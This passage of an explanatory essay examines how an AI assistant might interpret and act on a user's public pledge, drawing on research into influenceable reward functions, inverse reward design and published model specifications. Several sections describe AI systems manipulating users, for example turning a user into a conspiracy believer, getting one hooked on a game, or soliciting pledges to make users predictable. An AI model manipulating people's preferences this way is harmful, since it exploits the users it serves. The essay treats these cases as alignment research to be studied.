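A learner can look at whom she told for evidence of whether she wanted enforcement or wanted to impress. If she wants enforcement, she needs someone who will ask awkward questions and won't accept excuses. Few of her two thousand followers will notice in February that she has stopped going. Suppose that 40% of people who want enforcement choose a single strict friend, compared with 10% of those who want to impress. If the two motives were equally likely beforehand, that choice raises the probability that she wants enforcement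 from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. These figures are invented, and she may also want to impress the strict friend. Still, a learner that treated every public pledge as display would misjudge many people.

A human witness also has an advantage over a financial penalty, because when the concert-goer asks to be let off, her friend can try to judge whether she is just tired or has really changed her mind.

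### Asking in advance to be overruled

In psychiatry, this judgement can have much more serious consequences. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* describes documents in which people with mental illness ask, while they are well, for involuntary admission and treatment if they become unwell. Supporters say these directives give patients more control over their care, while critics object that they let clinicians override what a patient says at the time. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews the arguments in 50 articles.

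Patients' views received much less attention until Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey by the charity Bipolar UK. In late 2017 the charity sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 77% thought self-binding was a good idea, 10% thought it was a bad idea and 13% were undecided.

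The researchers then studied 565 written explanations. Supporters wrote 82% of them, undecided people 7% and opponents 12%. The share of supporters is higher here mainly because undecided people were much less likely to explain their answer. Many people gave more than one reason:

| Reason or concern | Supporters (463) | Undecided (37) | Opponents (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
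| Practical benefits, such as lower risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Greater control or autonomy | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Thinking during illness can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Practical harms, such as unsuitable treatment | 2% | 22% | 9% |
| Problems with writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Most supporters described illness as a definite shift in how they think. One wrote that when depressed they are "a different person with different thoughts, feelings and reactions". Another, who already had such an arrangement, said it "gives back the power to me".

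Opponents often appealed to the same values. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done that way, but expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive covering mania anyway. A common worry was that the writer might change their mind while well and forget to update the document, which could also happen with a pledge.

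The 77% probably overstates support for compulsory treatment. Respondents were first told that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. They were then asked about an advance care plan that would stay in force after the person stopped agreeing with it, with no mention of compulsion. The response rate, including carers, was only 5.61%. Most people who complete a long questionnaire are probably well at the time, so the survey is better evidence of what people want when well than of what they want when ill.

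Many respondents, however, had direct experience of what they were discussing. Among those who explained their answers, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been formally detained. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, linked interest in self-binding to experience of compulsory treatment and to trust in mental health services. Gergel and colleagues argue that these views challenge the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which wants to abolish all involuntary treatment.

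Although some patients spoke of becoming a different person, their case for a directive mostly resembles Parfit's example of the smoker. They want others to ignore a refusal that comes from clouded judgement. A severe episode also ends, and the patient can then say whether the treatment was right. The Russian will probably never return to the views of his youth, and nobody thinks the billionaires who withdrew from the Giving Pledge were having an episode. The concert-goer's reluctance on a wet Thursday may well pass by Friday, but she can still make decisions when she is tired, so the psychiatric case offers little support for overruling her.

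### When the system can change what she wants

Clinicians and friends mostly respond to a person's change of mind, but an AI system that talks to the person every day may also cause it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

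The usual mathematical model of an AI system's choices is a Markov decision process. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available, how each action changes the situation, and a reward function that scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, and the reward for one step becomes:

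R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation before the step, a is the system's action and s′ is the situation afterwards. The same step can score well under one θ and badly under another. If no single plan is best under every θ the person could reach, the designer has to decide which θ's scores count.

In one of the paper's examples, adding up the scores a person gives at each moment leads to manipulation. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who wants more. The first exposure scores −100, and each later one scores +100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards, so the best plan by this measure is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist.

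Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise:

| Definition | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Permits any influence that she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in her old preferences, or make her miserable for their sake |
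| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path, and still allows some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the system doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, counting only the next step | Allows quick manipulation such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
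| Privileged | Those of one "correct" state | Someone has to choose that state, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the states she could reach, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Following someone's initial wishes can make their life worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek strongly wants to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he hates it once he becomes one. A system that maximises reward according to his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing.

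To see how two of these definitions treat the concert-goer, take the version of her who is still trying to appreciate music. As in the earlier example, a concert scores −3 for her at first and might score 8 after two years of practice. Suppose the system can leave her on the sofa for 24 evenings, get her to 24 concerts, or get her hooked on a phone game. The game annoys her slightly now, at −1 an evening, but she would come to value it at 9. The totals are:

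| Plan | Scored by her initial tastes | Scored by the tastes she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0 | 0 |
| Concerts | −72 | 192 |
| Phone game | −24 | 216 |

A system that maximises initial reward leaves her on the sofa, because it counts her boredom but not her wish to outgrow it. A system that maximises final reward gets her hooked on the game. Neither system takes her to the concerts she pledged to attend.

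The designer could repair the initial-reward version by adding a separate term for her wish to become a listener. If that wish is worth 4 units a concert, each concert scores 1 and the system takes her to all 24. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences about how one's preferences should change, and they suggest adding them. Her pledge would be natural evidence for this term. But the system would keep taking her to concerts even if she listened carefully for a year and decided she had been wrong about music.

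Initial reward works better on the endorsement reading, where each concert is worth 2 units to her from the start and the system only needs to protect that value from her laziness. But initial reward gives the wrong result if she later abandons the value for good reasons.

Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples, which show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. Some of the safer definitions also require predicting how the person would have developed without the system, which would be hard if the person had relied on one for years. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

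### Becoming the people we wished we were

Carroll and colleagues class the proposal in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a privileged reward. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". The AI should do this where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He offered the proposal as a starting point that humanity could replace, and some of his thinking had changed within two days of writing it.

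In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. We can easily say that Fred really wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the killing, since it has to reflect the person Fred is trying to become as well as the person he is.

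This makes aspiration part of the target. The concert-goer's wish to love music would count even while concerts bored her. Yudkowsky also wants people to have a say in which of their desires the extrapolation includes, and the concert-goer's pledge could be evidence that she would include her wish to love music and leave out her desire to stay on the sofa. The proposal might also resolve some cases of mere display. If she wishes she were cultured only because she thinks her friends would admire her more, knowing that they wouldn't might end the wish.

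It is hard to work out who she would become. If Callard is right that an aspirant acts on a proleptic reason, whose full force she can't yet appreciate, then thinking faster from her present tastes won't reveal the result. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases in which the extrapolation could go several ways, and notes that uncertainty about what kind of person to be can affect millions of later decisions. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and says that including a wish to be better may add a lot of distance.

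He therefore gives the wishes of distant future selves more weight as reasons to prevent an action than as reasons to require one. If there were an 80% chance that our remote successors would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he says, that would probably be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it might not be a good reason to make anyone eat more of them. Similarly, a forecast that the concert-goer will come to love music might justify warning her before she gives away her grandmother's piano, but the forecast would have to be much more reliable to justify pushing her to go to concerts.

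Yudkowsky is stricter still about people who help their friends. He thinks they shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". By that standard, if a friend reminds the concert-goer in March why she made her pledge and she still wants to stop, the friend should let her.

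## What should a learning system do with a pledge it knows about?

Most pledges never lead to a clash like that. In October the concert-goer has been to one concert, missed another and disowned nothing. The AI assistant that runs her calendar and picks her music still has to respond to her pledge somehow, even if it just carries on as though she had never made one. It has five main options:

| Policy | Best case | Typical failure |
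|---|---|---|
| Enforce it: keep the evenings free and turn down clashing invitations | She loves the music and only needs a push | It goes on booking seats after she has fallen ill or lost interest |
| Count it as evidence of her present tastes: play her more classical music | She likes it already | It gives an aspirant music she can't yet enjoy, then treats her boredom as proof that she never meant it |
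| Support the learning: explain what to listen for and start with easier pieces | She is trying to acquire the value | She knows the music well and gets lessons when she wanted a push |
| Ignore it | She signed only because someone held out a pen | It leaves her on the sofa on the nights when she wanted help |
| Ask her | She knows her reasons, and her answer changes what it does | She gives a flattering answer, or gets tired of questions |

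Counting the pledge as evidence can go wrong quickly, though it looks like the most modest of these options. In an earlier example, a learner was 84% sure that the woman valued concerts after she bought her season ticket. Suppose it now plays her symphonies and she skips 20 of them. If each skip is 1.2 times as probable when she doesn't value the music as when she does, the 20 skips multiply the odds against her valuing it by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, leaving the learner only 12% sure. But an aspirant would also skip many symphonies at first, so the learner would give up on her when she had only just started.

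### Putting numbers on the choice

Enforcing, supporting and ignoring the pledge lead to different conduct, so we can compare what each would be worth to her. These payoffs are invented:

| Action | Endorsement | Identity | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold her to the plan | 10 | −6 | −2 |
| Help her learn to listen | 6 | −1 | 8 |
| Let it drop | 0 | 2 | −3 |

If the system holds her to the plan, the result will be very good if she already values the music, but very bad if she only wanted to look cultured. If the system lets the plan drop, she suffers no lasting harm if she already loves music, since she can try again next year. But if she is hoping to learn to value it, she may lose her best chance to do so.

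With the probabilities from the earlier worked update (0.18, 0.16 and 0.65), helping her learn is worth about 6.2, holding her to the plan −0.5, and letting it drop −1.6. This is expected, because aspiration was the most probable reading. But helping her learn was also the best option before she took the private listening course, when identity was the most probable reading (0.12, 0.53 and 0.35). It was then worth 3.0, compared with roughly 0 for letting the plan drop and −2.7 for holding her to it. The assistant shouldn't simply act on the likeliest reading, because some mistakes are much worse than others.

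How sure would it have to be to do something else? Suppose it has ruled out the identity reading, and let p be the probability of endorsement. Aspiration then has probability 1 − p, and the expected payoffs are:

hold her to the plan: 10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

help her learn: 6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p

Holding her to the plan is best when 12p − 2 is greater than 8 − 2p, which happens when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). Letting it drop is worth 3p − 3, which is never more than zero, so it is never best.

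Now suppose the assistant has ruled out endorsement, and let q be the probability of identity:

help her learn: −q + 8(1 − q) = 8 − 9q

let it drop: 2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3

Letting the pledge drop is the better choice only when q, the probability that she was showing off, is above 11/14, or about 79%. An assistant that was 75% sure she was showing off should still offer her a listening guide.

These thresholds are only as accurate as the payoffs used to calculate them. The most doubtful figure is probably the 6 units that a music-lover gets from help with listening. If she has played the violin since she was five, the help might be worth only 1. The second line of the first comparison then becomes 8 − 7p, and the threshold for holding her to the plan falls from 71% to 53%. An assistant could often check how much the help is worth to her by looking at what she already listens to.

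### When is it worth asking her?

A question has a cost, if only the irritation of answering it, and it can pay for itself only if some answer would change what the assistant does. At present the assistant would help her learn. If it found out for certain that she held the value, it would switch to holding her to the plan and gain 4 units. If it found out that the pledge was for show, it would let it drop and gain 3. With e and i as the probabilities of endorsement and identity, a perfectly reliable answer is therefore worth:

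4e + 3i = 4 × 0.18 + 3 × 0.16 ≈ 1.2

Asking is most valuable when the assistant is undecided. With identity ruled out and endorsement at the 5/7 threshold, a perfect answer would be worth about 2.9 units, compared with 0.5 at 95% endorsement.

Real answers are less reliable. The obvious question is why she made the pledge, but someone who made it to impress her friends is unlikely to admit it. Suppose such a person would always claim to love music and blame her laziness, while everyone else would answer truthfully. If the assistant hears "I love it, I'm just lazy", it can rule out aspiration, but endorsement is still only 53% likely, with identity as the alternative. Holding her to the plan is better than helping her learn only if the probability of endorsement is above 5/9, or 56%. The assistant would therefore go on helping her learn whatever she said, so the question would have no value.

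It would do better to ask whether she wants reminders, a listening guide or no help. Someone who made the pledge for show can say "nothing, thanks" without admitting it. If half the people like her said that and the other half asked for reminders, the question would be worth about 0.6 units, half the value of a perfect answer. That probably outweighs the bother of one short question on a quiet day.

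### What did she mean by "every month"?

If the assistant does hold her to the plan, it has to work out what the plan requires in situations she never mentioned. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues studied the same problem in robots in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and she writes a reward function that produces this behaviour on the grass and dirt she expects. The function doesn't penalise lava, which she didn't expect, so a robot that follows it literally drives into any lava it meets.

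Their solution is to treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants, to be interpreted in the light of the situations she wrote it for. They call the function she wrote the proxy and what she wants the true reward. They assume that people tend to write proxies that produce good results, by the standard of the true reward, in the situations they have in mind. With the softmax rule from the lunch model, this becomes:

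probability of a proxy ∝ exp(α × true value of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the proxy. Alice had no lava in mind, so she was equally likely to write this function whether she wanted to avoid lava or didn't care about it. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it. The robot stays uncertain about lava and, if it is cautious, goes around it. In simulations on a small grid, robots that reasoned this way did substantially better than robots that took the function literally.

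The concert-goer's words, "a concert every month for a year", are a proxy too. Say that she expected four of the twelve concerts to fall on wet nights, and that she could have added "weather permitting". There are two things she might want:

- **Rain or shine:** every concert is worth 1 unit to her. Her actual wording leads to 12 units and the softer wording to 8.
- **Fair weather only:** a concert on a wet night is worth −1. Her actual wording leads to 4 units and the softer wording to 8.

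With α at 0.5, she would choose the stricter wording 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. If the assistant began with even odds, the stricter wording would raise its estimate of the probability that she wants to go in the rain to 88%.

In January she develops tinnitus and her doctor tells her to avoid loud noise. She might want to go to concerts whatever happens to her hearing, or only while it is safe. She never thought about tinnitus when she made the pledge, so she would have worded it the same way in either case. The assistant can't tell from the pledge which she wants, and should rely on what it knows about people in general, nearly all of whom would rather keep their hearing.

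The method also helps when two things that used to occur together no longer do. In another test, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed about where the target was, but then only one of them detected a target on some squares. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one found a target that both sensors detected. When the concert-goer made her pledge, having her ticket scanned practically always meant hearing the music. If she starts leaving at the interval, it no longer does, and the assistant should look for concerts she will stay for.

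This method is harder to apply to people than to robots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could give the robot an exact copy of the setting Alice had designed for, but nobody can give the assistant a list of what the concert-goer imagined in September. The method also assumes that a person knows what she wants in familiar situations and makes mistakes only in new ones. That assumption fits the endorsement reading, but an aspirant may describe her goal wrongly even for familiar situations. And if she chose her words to impress her friends, they are better evidence of what her friends admire than of what she values.

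Researchers still use the basic idea. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models a system's stated objective as an approximation of one too complex to write down. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), after this kind of inference, a system can ask the user about the situations in which it is most uncertain. In the concert-goer's case, it would ask about tinnitus rather than rain.

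### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree with the assumption behind all of this, that the assistant's job is to find out what she wants and provide it. They propose aligning an AI system with the standards that suit its role, because people's preferences change and conflict. They want everyone with a stake in the system to help agree on those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

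On this view, the right policy depends on the kind of system. A concert hall's booking system should honour the ticket and otherwise leave her alone. A music tutor should support her learning even when she grumbles. A general assistant should probably act as a good human assistant would, by mentioning the concert on Thursday morning, accepting "not tonight" without a lecture, and raising the matter if she declines four times in a row.

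That seems sensible, and it doesn't require the assistant to settle which reading is true. But it works best where people already agree about the assistant's role. There are long-standing customs about how much a human assistant should nag an employer who has made a resolution, but nobody has comparable experience with an assistant that remembers everything and is available at any hour. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that negotiating standards burdens the people who have to take part, and that communities without good ways of deliberating may end up with worse standards. Li also recommends recording the reasons behind a preference. For a pledge this would be easy and very useful, since "my grandmother played the cello" and "everyone at work goes" point to different readings.

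In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran keep the goal of making people better off but restrict how a system may pursue it. They propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set a person's urges, goals, commitments and values against one another more than a set amount.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should not look back and wish that it had gone differently.
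- **Bounded influence:** the system may shift her preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Inner coherence is a reason for the assistant to help with pledges, and Kanwal and Tran mention commitment mechanisms as one way to bring choices into line with deeper commitments. Until the assistant knows more, empowerment is a reason to prefer refundable tickets.

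Bounded influence is the constraint that matters most to an aspirant, and whether a system meets it depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an aspirant's liking for classical music is 3 out of 10, and the assistant's lessons would raise it to 8 within a year. It would reach 4 without the assistant, or 7 with a human tutor. If the limit is a difference of 2 points at the end of the year, the lessons break it when compared with no assistant (a difference of 4) but not when compared with a tutor (a difference of 1). Kanwal and Tran accept that a tutor may be the right comparison in education. A pledge to learn something is a good reason to choose that baseline, because the aspirant has asked for the kind of influence a tutor has.

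The proposal is a sketch. Nobody could build an assistant from it yet, because it doesn't say how to measure liking, how to set the limits, or what to do when the constraints conflict. But it does explain why the same lessons could count as help for one person and manipulation for another who never asked for them.

### Recommenders that take instructions

Some recommenders can already act on what people say they want. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) describes one that runs on the user's side and works around the platform's own suggestions. The user states a requirement in ordinary language. A language model then looks through the platform's list of related items, opens the most promising one, and adds the suggestions on that page to its pool. It repeats this up to eight times before choosing ten items.

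Sato tested the user's own recommender on records of films, musical artists and household products, using 100 users from each. One requirement was a list with five films from before 1990 and five from later. The platform's recommender, which Sato simulated, never produced such a list, while the user's own recommender did so 68% of the time. The user's own recommender also raised the average number of musical genres in a list from 2.5 to 4.3, and the share of lists balanced between cheap and expensive products from 16% to 64%.

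A listener who had pledged to explore beyond her usual artists could therefore get a recommender to follow that pledge, even if the company running the platform would rather play her more of the same. But Sato chose the requirements, and no real person saw the lists, so the experiment shows only that such a system can follow an instruction. It did not test whether people would listen to what the system found, or would be glad of the instruction a month later.

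Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* that users keep an "intent layer", an editable record of how they want systems to treat them, including temporary goals, things to avoid and limits on what a system may do without permission. They point out that a system with such a record must still choose between what attracts the user now, what she has instructed, what seems good for her and what she committed to earlier. They don't claim to settle how it should choose.

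They also suggest storing each entry with its scope, date, source and level of confidence, and keeping what the user said apart from what the system inferred. Pledges need this treatment. The entry "Likes classical music: 84%" omits nearly everything that helps to interpret a pledge. A better entry would be "Promised three friends in September to attend monthly until next August; nobody prompted her", which includes the details that distinguish the possible interpretations and a date after which the entry can expire.

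### What developers tell their models

AI companies have begun to publish rules on these matters. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

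Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that comes close to the concert-goer's case. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond after thinking more carefully, such as by recognising that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise such points and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made", or privately decide what she "really" wants.

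This amounts to a policy of asking, with some support for learning. It rules out an assistant that predicts she will come to love Brahms and books the seats on that basis. It gives less guidance about pledges, because a pledge is a decision rather than a prediction. She made that decision in September, and on a wet Thursday she decides again. The model can remind her of the earlier decision, but the passage doesn't settle how much weight it should carry. Her case would have been a good difficult example for the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

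Mowshowitz also summarises new guidance that the model should adjust to a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. If she asks for a comedy to watch tonight, the assistant should find her one, whatever she promised in September.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. When Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, it said that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though Claude might not always live up to it. An approach based on character is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant. It should cope better with unforeseen cases, but the user will find it harder to predict how much her assistant will nag her.

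### Being managed, even for one's own good

The payoff table leaves out the annoyance of being managed. People may resent it even when it works, and an adult may not want her phone to try to improve her. Suppose this annoyance lowers her payoff by some number of units if the system holds her to the plan or helps her learn, but not if it lets the pledge drop. With the probabilities from before she took the course, helping her learn was 3 units better than letting the pledge drop, so more than 3 units of annoyance would make letting it drop the better choice, compared with nearly 8 units after the course.

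So the charge of paternalism is strongest when there is little evidence. It is weaker when she has asked for the help, as she did when she told the assistant to keep reminding her, than when an assistant finds her pledge in an old message to a friend and starts acting on it. In that second case, the assistant could reasonably mention the pledge once and do nothing more unless she says yes.

The payoffs also involve a subtler kind of paternalism. Whoever decided that being dragged to concerts is worth −6 to a woman who wants to look cultured probably thought looking cultured was a shallow aim. She might disagree, so the assistant could let her correct the table, or at least show her which assumptions it is using.

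### When the system asks for the pledge

The woman made her pledge without being asked, but a system could also ask for one. Imagine a streaming service whose designers reward it for predicting what people will watch. One user watches a documentary on half of her evenings, so the service can predict whether she will watch one with only 50% accuracy. It then invites her to pledge to watch one every evening for a month. She agrees and watches one on 80% of evenings, and the service's accuracy rises to 80%. Its predictions improved because the pledge made her more predictable, and it may not understand her any better than before.

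As with the gym contracts, her agreement is weak evidence that she wanted this, but pledging may lead her to want it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice can change what people like, especially when their preferences are weak or uncertain. Someone with no strong views on documentaries may come to like them because she pledged, and the service would then treat the pledge as an accurate measure of her tastes.

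Asking a user a question therefore always influences her a little, even when the assistant is the one asking. But a question about what help she wants is much less likely to change her than a button that invites a promise. A designer could reduce the problem by leaving a random group of users unprompted and checking whether the pledges improve predictions of what that group enjoys. The designer could also refuse to reward the system for predicting behaviour that its own prompts caused. Neither measure would stop a company that profits from the extra viewing. Liu and colleagues warn that commercial influence can start to look like manipulation when an assistant speaks as an adviser, and a pledge that a company solicits for its own benefit is a good example.

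### Would people stop making pledges?

If people learn that systems use their pledges as data, some may stop making them. A man who tells his friends that he is giving up drinking may not want this to affect the advertisements he sees, let alone his insurance. Liu and colleagues worry as much about what a system can infer from a detailed profile as about what the profile contains, and a pledge to stop drinking implies a lot about the person making it.

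People who stop pledging may not be typical pledgers. Suppose that of 100 pledgers, 40 already hold the value, 30 want the identity and 30 are aspirants. Aspirants have the most reason to be wary, because they are unsure of themselves and may not want a permanent record of an attempt that could fail. People who want the identity have the least reason, since a record can only make their pledge more widely known. If 10 of those who already hold the value, none of those who want the identity and 20 of the aspirants stop pledging, 70 people are left. The share of aspirants falls from 30% to 14%, and the share who want the identity rises from 30% to 43%. Pledges would then be weaker evidence of people's values, and the assistant would no longer know about many of the people it could help most.

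The figures are invented, and the effect could be the opposite if people found that pledging got them better help. A company could test this by telling a random half of its users that their pledges will shape their recommendations, then comparing the number and kind of pledges each half makes.

For now, it is probably safest to let people decide what each pledge is used for. OpenAI has argued that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does. For pledges, that could mean a setting with three choices: "remind me", "help me learn", or "keep this between me and my friends". Liu and colleagues want users to be able to limit the purposes for which systems use their profiles, and to withdraw permission later. The man who is giving up drinking could then choose to receive reminders but not advertisements.
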